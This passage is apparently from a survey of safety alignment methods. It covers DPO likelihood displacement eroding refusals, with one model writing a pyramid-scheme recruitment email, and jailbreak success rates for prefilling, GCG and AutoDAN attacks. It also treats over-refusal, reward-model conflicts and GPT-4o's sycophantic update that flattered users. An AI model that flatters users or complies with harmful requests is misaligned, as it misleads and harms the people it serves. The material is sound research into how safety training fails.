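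The models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. In one, the model might say that it cannot write a certain email, and in the other that it can't help with that email. Training a model to prefer one to the other teaches it almost nothing about safety and closely resembles training it to prefer "No" to "Never".

One pass of DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on the held-out requests fell by similar amounts. In one example, both of Llama's original answers declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after DPO the model wrote a warm invitation. Helpfulness data can't explain the drop, because the training set contained only harmful requests. A related preference loss, IPO, also reduced refusals.

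Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two compliant answers, and refusal rates fell in both cases. The result for compliant pairs matches the toy example less closely, because the preferred answers that lost probability weren't refusals. Training on those pairs also favours compliant answers, so displacement may not be the only reason refusal rates fell.

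### Filtering pairs or adding a supervised term

If near-identical pairs cause the damage, removing them should help. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. They compared this with adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. They also tried a separate set of pairs that matched a refusal with a compliant answer. Various models wrote these answers, and people labelled them. The table gives the average change in the preferred answers' log-probability.

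| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Prevented the fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Raised refusals more than the supervised term did |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |

With filtering, the preferred answers still lost a great deal of probability, but refusal rates improved more than with the supervised term, which reversed that loss. Filtering therefore didn't stop likelihood displacement, but it apparently changed which answers gained probability, probably in favour of other refusals. In Menezes and colleagues' Manacá experiment, by contrast, the preferred refusals gained probability, but the model still refused none of the test requests.

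The filtered run also involved much less training. It used 5% of the training set, or about 18 pairs, which would fit in one batch at the reported batch size of 32. The full set needs about twelve batches. Less training could explain why refusals didn't fall, though not why they rose. A run on a random 5% of the pairs would separate the effect of filtering from the effect of less training, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The run on human-labelled pairs is also an imperfect control, because its learning rate was one-fifth that of the other runs.

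### Suppressing harmful answers without teaching refusal

The DPO loss has another weakness in safety training besides displacement. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO does more to suppress harmful answers than to teach refusal, even when each preference pair clearly contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer.

Their argument starts from the strength of each DPO update, which is proportional to

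$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\}}}.$$

This factor equals one-half at the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical, and shrinks as the gap between the log-ratios widens. With $\beta=0.5$, the value used in the experiments, a gap of 10 reduces it to less than 0.01. The model then gets almost no further training towards refusal from that pair, whether the gap grew because the refusal became much more likely or because the harmful answer became much less likely. The loss also doesn't directly penalize harmful answers that appear in none of the pairs.

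Their alternative, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), trains refusal and suppression separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DOOR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta\big(y_w\mid x\oplus y_{l,<k}\big)-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_w$ is a refusal, $y_l$ is a harmful answer, and $x\oplus y_{l,<k}$ is the prompt followed by the start of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point. The first term is ordinary supervised training that teaches the model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. Making the harmful answer unlikely weakens DPO's push towards refusal, but not this term's. The second term lowers the harmful answer's probability relative to the reference model. Zhao and colleagues mixed this loss with supervised training on harmless instructions to preserve the model's general ability.

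A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives some tokens in the refusal more influence. The weight on token $y_t$ is

$$w_t=\left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau},$$

where $\pi^*$ is a model with stronger safety training, in practice one trained with DPO, and $\tau$ controls how much the weights vary. With $\tau=5$, a token that is ten times as likely under the safer model gets a weight of about 1.6. Words such as "cannot", which turn an answer towards refusal, tend to get higher weights.

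The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The first four columns give success rates for four standard kinds of attack, where lower is safer. The last column gives the refusal rate on XSTest, which Zhao and colleagues use to measure over-refusal.

| Training | Multi-turn | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 40.9% |
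| Supervised refusal training | 51.1% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 52.1% | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 48.9% | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 44.7% | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.0% |

DPO made the model safer on three of the four attacks and left the fourth unchanged, but it improved safety less than DOOR did. The largest difference between the two methods was on prefilling, the attack most similar to DOOR's training on partly written harmful answers. Supervised refusal training alone achieved most of DOOR's gain there, and the suppression term mainly helped against the GCG and AutoDAN attacks. On Gemma-2-2B, however, the multi-turn attack succeeded less often after DPO (44.6% of the time) than after DOOR (52.5%).

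DPO's update gives equal weight to raising the probability of the refusal and lowering that of the harmful answer, so the formula itself doesn't favour suppression. The evidence for an imbalance comes from testing the trained models against prefilling, where the DPO model behaved more like one trained only to suppress harmful answers than like one trained on refusals.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much each method changed the model's predictions at each position in an answer. DPO mostly changed the first few tokens, while supervised training with partly written harmful answers changed later positions too. This suggests that a DPO-trained model may reliably begin with a refusal but have little training in recovering if it starts to comply. When the answer already had a harmful opening, DPO also made the words of a refusal less likely than in the original model, but this doesn't show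 that the model refused fewer requests without such an opening.

### Later work on similar pairs

No independent team appears to have repeated the refusal experiment, but later studies have found related effects. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to a problem and compares their rewards. When the researchers applied one update at a time on mathematics problems, some correct answers gained almost no probability or lost some. Correct answers usually gained much more when the researchers stopped penalising incorrect ones. The problem was worst when the incorrect answers were nearly right. The theory predicts this, but the paper's analysis relies on the same assumption about free embeddings.

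Removing the penalty altogether lowered average performance by 1.3%, so Deng and colleagues instead reduced it only for the tokens that did most to lower the correct answers' probability. They criticise filtering because it discards data. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. It reports that displacement is worse when incorrect answers resemble correct ones, or when the model already assigns the incorrect answers a low probability.

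Training pairs can also work poorly when the preferred and rejected answers are very different. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO to six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the same 10,000 safety prompts but answers from different sources. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the trained models gave harmful answers to between 30% and 66% of test requests, depending on the model. When each model wrote both answers and a reward model ranked them, the range was 1% to 29%.

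That seems to contradict Razin and colleagues, whose models also wrote both answers. But most of their pairs contained two refusals, so the preferred answer was rarely the safer one. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that pairs from different models cause the opposite problem. A simple classifier could distinguish GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, so DPO could widen the gap by teaching the model GPT-4o's style without making it safer. They couldn't identify the features responsible, and matching the answers for length, formatting or relevance made little difference.

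The safest models were trained on pairs that the classifier could separate moderately well. A good safety pair may therefore need answers that are similar in style but differ in safety. The evidence is limited because each model was tested on only 100 prompts. The full results also omit the supervised checkpoints, so they show which datasets produced safer models, but not whether DPO on any of these datasets made a model less safe than before.

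Researchers have also tried changing how training uses difficult pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses ambiguous pairs as information about which way to adjust the model instead of training on them directly with a DPO-style loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies DPO with a supervised term, the remedy that helped less than filtering in the refusal experiment. It also cites a comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants significantly outperformed ordinary DPO, so a loss that reduces displacement may not produce a better model.

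### Drops after training on helpfulness data

Displacement explains the refusal experiment well because most of its pairs were nearly identical. It also fits DPO's success on clearly contrasting safety pairs, such as those Alami and colleagues used. It is much less certain that displacement explains why safety falls after training on general preference data.

Besides their UltraFeedback runs, Lu and colleagues applied DPO with preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Average refusal of harmful requests also fell, by 9.1 percentage points from the supervised checkpoint for the model that had finished pretraining on web text and by 6.8 points for the one that had finished on safety text. The fall alone doesn't show whether displacement contributed, because labels that favor fuller answers could make a model comply more often even if every preferred answer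 became more likely.

Displacement could still play a part. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair also changes the probability of related answers in other pairs, which it calls semantic spillover. Razin and colleagues show mathematically that additional pairs can lower a preferred answer's probability, most obviously when the pairs' labels conflict. A preference dataset might also contain some near-identical refusals. Tülu 3's dataset included safety prompts, but its labels didn't take harmlessness into account, so some pairs may have ranked one refusal above another for reasons unrelated to safety.

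Researchers could test this on Tülu 3 because its supervised checkpoint and preference data are public. They could remove the safety pairs with the highest length-adjusted CHES scores, run DPO again from the same checkpoint and compare the result with a run that removed the same number of safety pairs at random. If the model trained without the high-scoring pairs kept more of its resistance to jailbreaks than the one trained without the random pairs, displacement would explain at least part of the original drop in resistance.

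## What is lost when helpfulness and harmlessness share one score

Likelihood displacement arises when a language model learns from preference pairs. Safety can also suffer earlier, when developers combine labels made for different purposes into one score. HH-RLHF, for example, contains both helpfulness and harmlessness labels. A reward model trained on both learns which answer the crowdworkers preferred, but not whether they were judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

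Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It can be anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the labelling instructions or the labeller's identity. They proved that a reward model trained on such labels ranks answers by how often they win comparisons, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The rule ignores how much better one answer is than another, so a slight gain in helpfulness can outweigh a serious harm.

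### Why the score counts wins

Let $u(a,z)$ be the value of answer $a$ in hidden context $z$. A labeller in that context picks the answer with the higher value, or picks at random if the values are equal. Averaging over contexts gives $p(a,b)$, the chance that answer $a$ beats answer $b$. The Borda count of an answer is then

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b),$$

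where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers, and an answer's comparison with itself counts as one half. The theorem states that a reward model $r$ trained with the Bradley–Terry loss has $r(a)>r(b)$ exactly when $\mathrm{BC}(a)>\mathrm{BC}(b)$.

The reason lies in a condition that holds for every answer when the loss is at its minimum:

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c).$$

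The left side is the average number of other answers that the reward model predicts $a$ will beat. The right side is the average number it beats in the labels. A higher score raises an answer's predicted chance of beating each other answer, so the answer with more wins in the labels must get the higher score.

The proof assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. The loss must also have a minimum, and adding a small penalty on large scores guarantees this. Real datasets usually have only a few answers to each prompt, so the theorem can at best approximate a real reward model's scores.

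DPO uses no separate reward model, but Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with enough data, DPO's log-ratios also rank answers by Borda count.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a model can respond to a harmful request by complying fully, giving safe partial help or refusing. 60% of the labels reward helpfulness and rank the answers in that order, while the other 40% reward harmlessness and rank them in reverse. The Borda scores below leave out each answer's comparison with itself, which doesn't affect how the answers rank.

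| Answer | Borda score | Value for helpfulness | Value for harmlessness | Weighted average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0.6 | 1 | −10 | −3.4 |
| Safe partial help | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full compliance wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers, so it has the highest Borda score. Its average value is $0.6\times1+0.4\times(-10)=-3.4$, by far the lowest. A reward model fitted to these labels would give the answers scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. If the harm were −1,000 instead of −10, the labels and scores would stay the same.

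Partial help has the highest average value, but it ranks first on neither criterion. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the option with the highest total value is not the best for any single query and loses under the Borda count.

The same mechanism can cause over-refusal. If 60% of the labels rewarded harmlessness, refusal would have the highest Borda score, even though partial help would still have the best average value (0.2). The Borda count can also favour a middling answer that few people strongly want. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers short summaries, another strongly prefers long ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries, even though short and long ones have higher average values. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency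 could make models seem bland and cautious even without safety training.

Labellers can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. In the worked example, the harmlessness labellers could claim to prefer partial help to refusal. Partial help would then score 0.7, ahead of compliance at 0.6.

The theorem describes how answers are ranked. It doesn't show whether tuning will make a model less safe than its starting model, because that also depends on how safe the starting model was. Tülu 3's labels are a different case because they left out harmlessness instead of mixing it with helpfulness.

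### How much information the labels keep

Hidden context doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned order matches the order of average values if hidden context adds an independent random amount to each answer's value, and these amounts all come from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution. Harmful requests are unlikely to meet this condition. In the worked example, changing the criterion changes the value of compliance by 11 points but doesn't change the value of refusal.

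They also proved that no method can always rank answers by average value from comparisons alone. Suppose answer A is always worth 0, and answer B is worth 3 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half. B wins half of the comparisons and has an average value of 1. If B were instead worth 1 in half of the contexts and −3 in the other half, it would still win half of the comparisons, but its average value would be −1. Both cases produce the same share of wins, so collecting more comparisons can't show which answer is better.

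These results assume that a labeller always chooses the answer with the higher value. Real people are probably less consistent when two answers are close in value, so how often they choose each one gives some information about the size of the difference. Suppose each labeller in the worked example follows the Bradley–Terry model with the values in the table. Helpfulness labellers would prefer compliance to partial help only 55% of the time, while harmlessness labellers would almost always choose partial help. The Borda scores would become 0.63 for partial help, 0.48 for refusal and 0.38 for compliance, which ranks the answers in the same order as their average values.

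Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang's *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studied how much this kind of noise limits the damage. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a training method achieves. Values run from 0 to 1, and a number $k$ measures how consistently people choose the answer they value more. For large $k$, RLHF's distortion is at least about $k$, even when training sets no limit on how far the tuned model can move from its reference model. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with $k$. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

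Nash learning from human feedback does better because it uses the win rates between pairs of answers instead of reducing them to one score per answer. Its distortion is about $k/2$, with or without the limit. No method can guarantee a lower distortion if each person provides only one comparison. These bounds describe the worst possible populations of labellers, so a typical loss could be much smaller.

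How often each answer appears in the comparison data also affects the ranking. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups disagree about which of two answers is better. Raising the share of a third answer in the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of those two, although nobody's preferences have changed. A developer could therefore change how a refusal ranks against a harmful answer by sampling other kinds of answer more often.

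### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and treats the score as normally distributed. The predicted chance that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

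where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Both learn from ordinary preference pairs, without a record of the criterion behind each label.

A developer can then rank answers by a pessimistic score, such as the 1st percentile of each distribution. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is about −3.7, compared with −0.7 for the refusal, so the pessimistic score ranks the refusal higher.

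To test the method, the researchers trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF. Their first attempt showed that the criterion for each pair, helpfulness or harmlessness, wasn't really hidden in the original dataset. Most prompts in the harmlessness section are attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so the reward model could recognise them and apply the right criterion. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs using the opposite criterion.

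They then took 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model rated the harmful answer higher. They also measured how often each model rated the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts higher.

| Labels and scoring | Preferred the harmful answer | Chose the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
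| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean-and-deviation DPL | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, pessimistic score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ten-score DPL | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution didn't help without the pessimistic score. Both versions of DPL then rated the harmful answer higher more often than the ordinary reward model did. With the pessimistic score, the ten-score version made 25 such errors, compared with 47 for the ordinary model. Even if these two models had made none of the same errors, chance would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. The other version made 38 errors with the pessimistic score, but that improvement is less certain.

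Distributional preference learning (DPL) can also help detect hidden context. In the mean-and-deviation version, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the two sets of labels were mixed.

A wide spread shows disagreement, not necessarily harm. In the worked example, every comparison splits 60 to 40, so the labels give no reason to assign compliance a wider spread than refusal. The experiment also tested only how reward models rank existing answers. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these models or measure over-refusal.

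A later method keeps a varied collection of reward models instead of one model that predicts a spread of scores. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) started from a trained reward model and made many versions of its last layer. They went through the preference pairs in random order, discarding the versions that ranked each pair wrongly unless every remaining version did. Repeating this with different orders and small random changes produced a collection that covered conflicting preferences.

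On the same jailbreak measure, the collection's average score ranked the harmful answer higher 17.6% of the time, and a pessimistic score did so 15.0% of the time. Helpfulness accuracy was about 66% in both cases. The method therefore achieved most of the benefit with less pessimism, but the ten-score version of DPL still had the lowest error rate.

### Small reward models trained on both goals

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) looks for conflict between the two goals without relabelling HH-RLHF. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models from six small language models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels or both, using three random seeds for each combination of language model and labels. The table shows how often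 the reward models gave the higher score to the right kind of answer, averaged over sizes and seeds.

| Test | Right choice | Harmlessness labels | Helpfulness labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refuse | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests | Refuse | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | Refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts | Answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

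The models trained on harmlessness labels almost always scored refusals higher, even for harmless prompts, while those trained on helpfulness labels nearly always scored answers higher. Only the models trained on both could distinguish XSTest's unsafe prompts from its harmless ones to any useful degree. But on dangerous requests, these mixed models scored a harmful answer above a refusal more than half of the time. Optimising a language model against these models' scores could weaken its refusals of those requests.

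To measure what mixed training loses, Tanwar and Atanasova took the test items that at least one single-goal model got right and calculated the share that the mixed model also got right. This share averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. It was highest on standard instruction-following (up to 0.96) and lowest on tests with answers that look helpful but don't follow the instructions (about 0.24).

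Low retention doesn't necessarily mean that the goals interfere with each other. Suppose all three models guessed at random between two answers. On 75% of the items, at least one of the two single-goal models would be right, and the mixed model would be right on half of those. Retention would then be 0.5 without any interference. Some of the tests were hard enough for guessing to matter, so the averages are hard to interpret.

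### What the shared neurons do

Tanwar and Atanasova also tried to locate the conflict inside the reward models. They found the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each kind of data and set their activations to zero. In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by about 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5.

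Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons for each goal also suppress the other. A simpler possible explanation is that damage made these single-goal models guess more often, since their accuracy on nearly every test with two answers moved towards 50%. Guessing would lower accuracy where it had been high and raise it where it had been worse than chance. Switching off random neurons had less effect, but highly active neurons may matter more to the whole network.

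About half of the neurons picked out for helpfulness and harmlessness were the same, compared with 30% when the same number were chosen at random from each layer. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered harmlessness scores by 10 points and helpfulness scores by 4.4. Switching off neurons linked to only one goal lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

A final experiment replaced the shared neurons' activations in a mixed model with those from a single-goal model. On harmlessness tests, activations from the helpfulness and harmlessness models usually changed accuracy in opposite directions. On a scale from −1 (always opposite) to +1 (always the same), the agreement score was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. This supports the idea that the two goals compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tests the score was only −0.04, so the evidence for competition comes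 mainly from the eight harmlessness tests.

These models are very small by current standards, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. The next table compares the sizes. The first two columns of figures show each model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs of the kind it was trained on, and the last column shows how often the mixed model preferred a refusal to a dangerous answer.

| Starting model | Single-goal models, average | Mixed model | Mixed model, dangerous requests |
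|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.5% | 64.4% | 15.3% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.5% | 68.5% | 35.7% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.1% | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 69.7% | 64.9% | 37.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.7% | 68.2% | 47.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 70.6% | 64.7% | 44.3% |

In SmolLM2, the accuracy lost by mixing the labels fell from about 6 points to 1 as the models grew, and performance on dangerous requests improved greatly. Larger models may be better at recognising from the prompt which criterion applies, which Llama-2-7B did with the original labels. GPT-2 showed no such trend, and results for its large version varied considerably between training runs. These experiments therefore don't show how much of the conflict would remain in a reward model with tens of billions of parameters. Bai and colleagues' much larger models stayed very helpful after training on both kinds of data.

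### Reward signals in the GPT-4o rollback

Combining reward signals has also caused problems in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem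 worse. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

A small change in weights can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.68 to 0.62. At 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published the real scores or weights.

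OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

The case concerns flattery, and OpenAI reports no change in how often the model gave harmful answers to malicious requests. It also differs from the hidden-context problem because OpenAI knew which signal each score came from. Keeping the signals separate let the company adjust their weights, but it still had to choose weights that kept the other signals from weakening the main one.

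## Training with separate helpfulness and safety signals

A developer who has separate helpfulness and safety scores has to combine them to train one model. One way is to add the scores in fixed proportions, as a weighted sum. The other is to set a limit on harm, called a constraint, and train the model to be as helpful as possible within it.

Let $r(x,y)$ be an answer's helpfulness reward and $c(x,y)$ its cost, a score that is higher for more harmful answers. The two objectives are

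$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\nu\,c(x,y)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;\;\text{subject to}\;\;\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le b.$$

The averages are over prompts and the model's own answers, and both objectives normally also include the KL penalty. A developer chooses the weight $\nu$ to set how much extra helpfulness can make up for a unit of harm, and the limit $b$ to set how much harm is acceptable on average.

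### Outcomes that a weighted sum can miss

Suppose that training could produce only three models, with these invented averages.

| Model | Helpfulness | Cost | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 10 | 10 | $10-10\nu$ |
| Moderate | 4 | 5 | $4-5\nu$ |
| Strict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models are on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which one objective can't improve without the other getting worse. But no value of the weight $\nu$ gives the moderate model the highest sum. The permissive model has the highest sum when $\nu$ is below 1, and the strict model does when $\nu$ is above 1. At exactly 1, those two tie at 0 and the moderate model scores −1. A constraint can select the moderate model. A cost limit of 6 rules out the permissive model, and the moderate model is the more helpful of the remaining two.

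The weighted sum fails here because the example doesn't allow blends. A model that acted permissively half of the time and strictly the other half would average 5 on both measures, making it more helpful than the moderate model and equal to it on the other measure. If training could produce every such blend, each point on the frontier would have the best weighted sum, or tie for it, for some choice of weights. Real training can't reach every possible model, so weighted sums may still miss some of these points. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this limitation as one reason to look beyond weighted sums.

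Developers usually enforce a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training. In the form given in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-b)\big].$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the three-model example, suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, the limit is 6, and each step changes $\lambda$ by a tenth of the difference between the cost and the limit. The permissive model is best at first, and its cost is 4 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.9 and then to 1.3, where the strict model becomes best. The strict model's cost is 6 under the limit, so $\lambda$ drops to 0.7 and the permissive model is best again.

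The multiplier therefore never settles on the moderate model, because the objective at any moment is still a weighted sum. It selects the permissive model 60% of the time, which gives an average cost of exactly 6. Real training changes a model gradually and may settle somewhere in between, but the example shows that a method can meet an average limit by alternating between extremes.

### Safe RLHF

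*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this kind of constrained training to RLHF. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If one answer explained how to become a serial killer and another refused, the first could rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

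The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model $c_\psi$ with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_C(\psi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(c_\psi(x,y_1)-c_\psi(x,y_2)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_1c_\psi(x,y_1)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_2c_\psi(x,y_2)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_1$ is the more harmful answer, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term ranks the two answers. The other terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. This gives the scores the fixed point that an ordinary reward model lacks.

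PPO then trained the language model, with relative weights of $1/(1+\lambda)$ on reward and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on cost. After each step, the multiplier changed according to

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar c_k-b),$$

where $\bar c_k$ is a moving average of the cost and $\alpha$ sets the speed. In the final round of training, $\lambda$ started at 1, $\alpha$ was 0.04 and the limit was −3. An average cost of −1 would be 2 above the limit and would raise $\lambda$ to 1.08 after one step and 1.18 after two. The weight on cost would keep rising, and at an increasing rate, until the average fell below −3.

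Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, starting from Alpaca-7B, a supervised checkpoint. In each round they collected new answers and labels, retrained the reward and cost models, and tuned the language model again. The first round, with a cost limit of 0, shifted the answers towards lower costs. Before the second round, the researchers began attacking the latest model to find new training prompts and lowered the limit to −3. Harmful answers became rarer. By the third round the model was already fairly safe, and most of the improvement was in helpfulness.

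Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round of training. When people compared the two models' answers, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. This is strong evidence of improvement over a supervised checkpoint that had little safety training, but the study doesn't compare the final model with the pretrained LLaMA.

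### Did separating the signals help?

To test the value of separate labels, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers give a single overall preference for the first round's answers, then used those labels for ordinary RLHF. Agreement between crowdworkers was 61.65%, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged each separately. The model became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. The labels and the training objective both changed, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

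In a second test, Dai and colleagues kept the separate reward and cost models but combined them with a fixed weight, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other. The middle weights, 1 and 2, gave a better balance but still did worse than the changing multiplier when GPT-4 compared the models' answers with Alpaca-7B's.

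### What an average limit allows

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but they limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer. With an average, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. If 99 answers have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −3.46, which meets even the stricter limit of −3. A stricter limit makes this offsetting harder but doesn't prevent it.

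*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that change the constraint. HC-RLHF adds a high-confidence statistical guarantee that the model meets its safety requirement. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, so it can account for the worst answers as well as the average.

### MODPO's margin

Safe RLHF needs several extra models and repeated sampling of new answers. Direct methods avoid most of this by building the safety signal into a DPO-style loss.

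Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, did this for weighted sums with multi-objective DPO (MODPO). In their safety experiments, they trained a reward model $r_s$ on harmlessness preferences and then tuned the language model on helpfulness preferences. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on safety, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta\,\{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\}-(1-w)\{r_s(x,y_w)-r_s(x,y_l)\}}{w}\right)\right],$$

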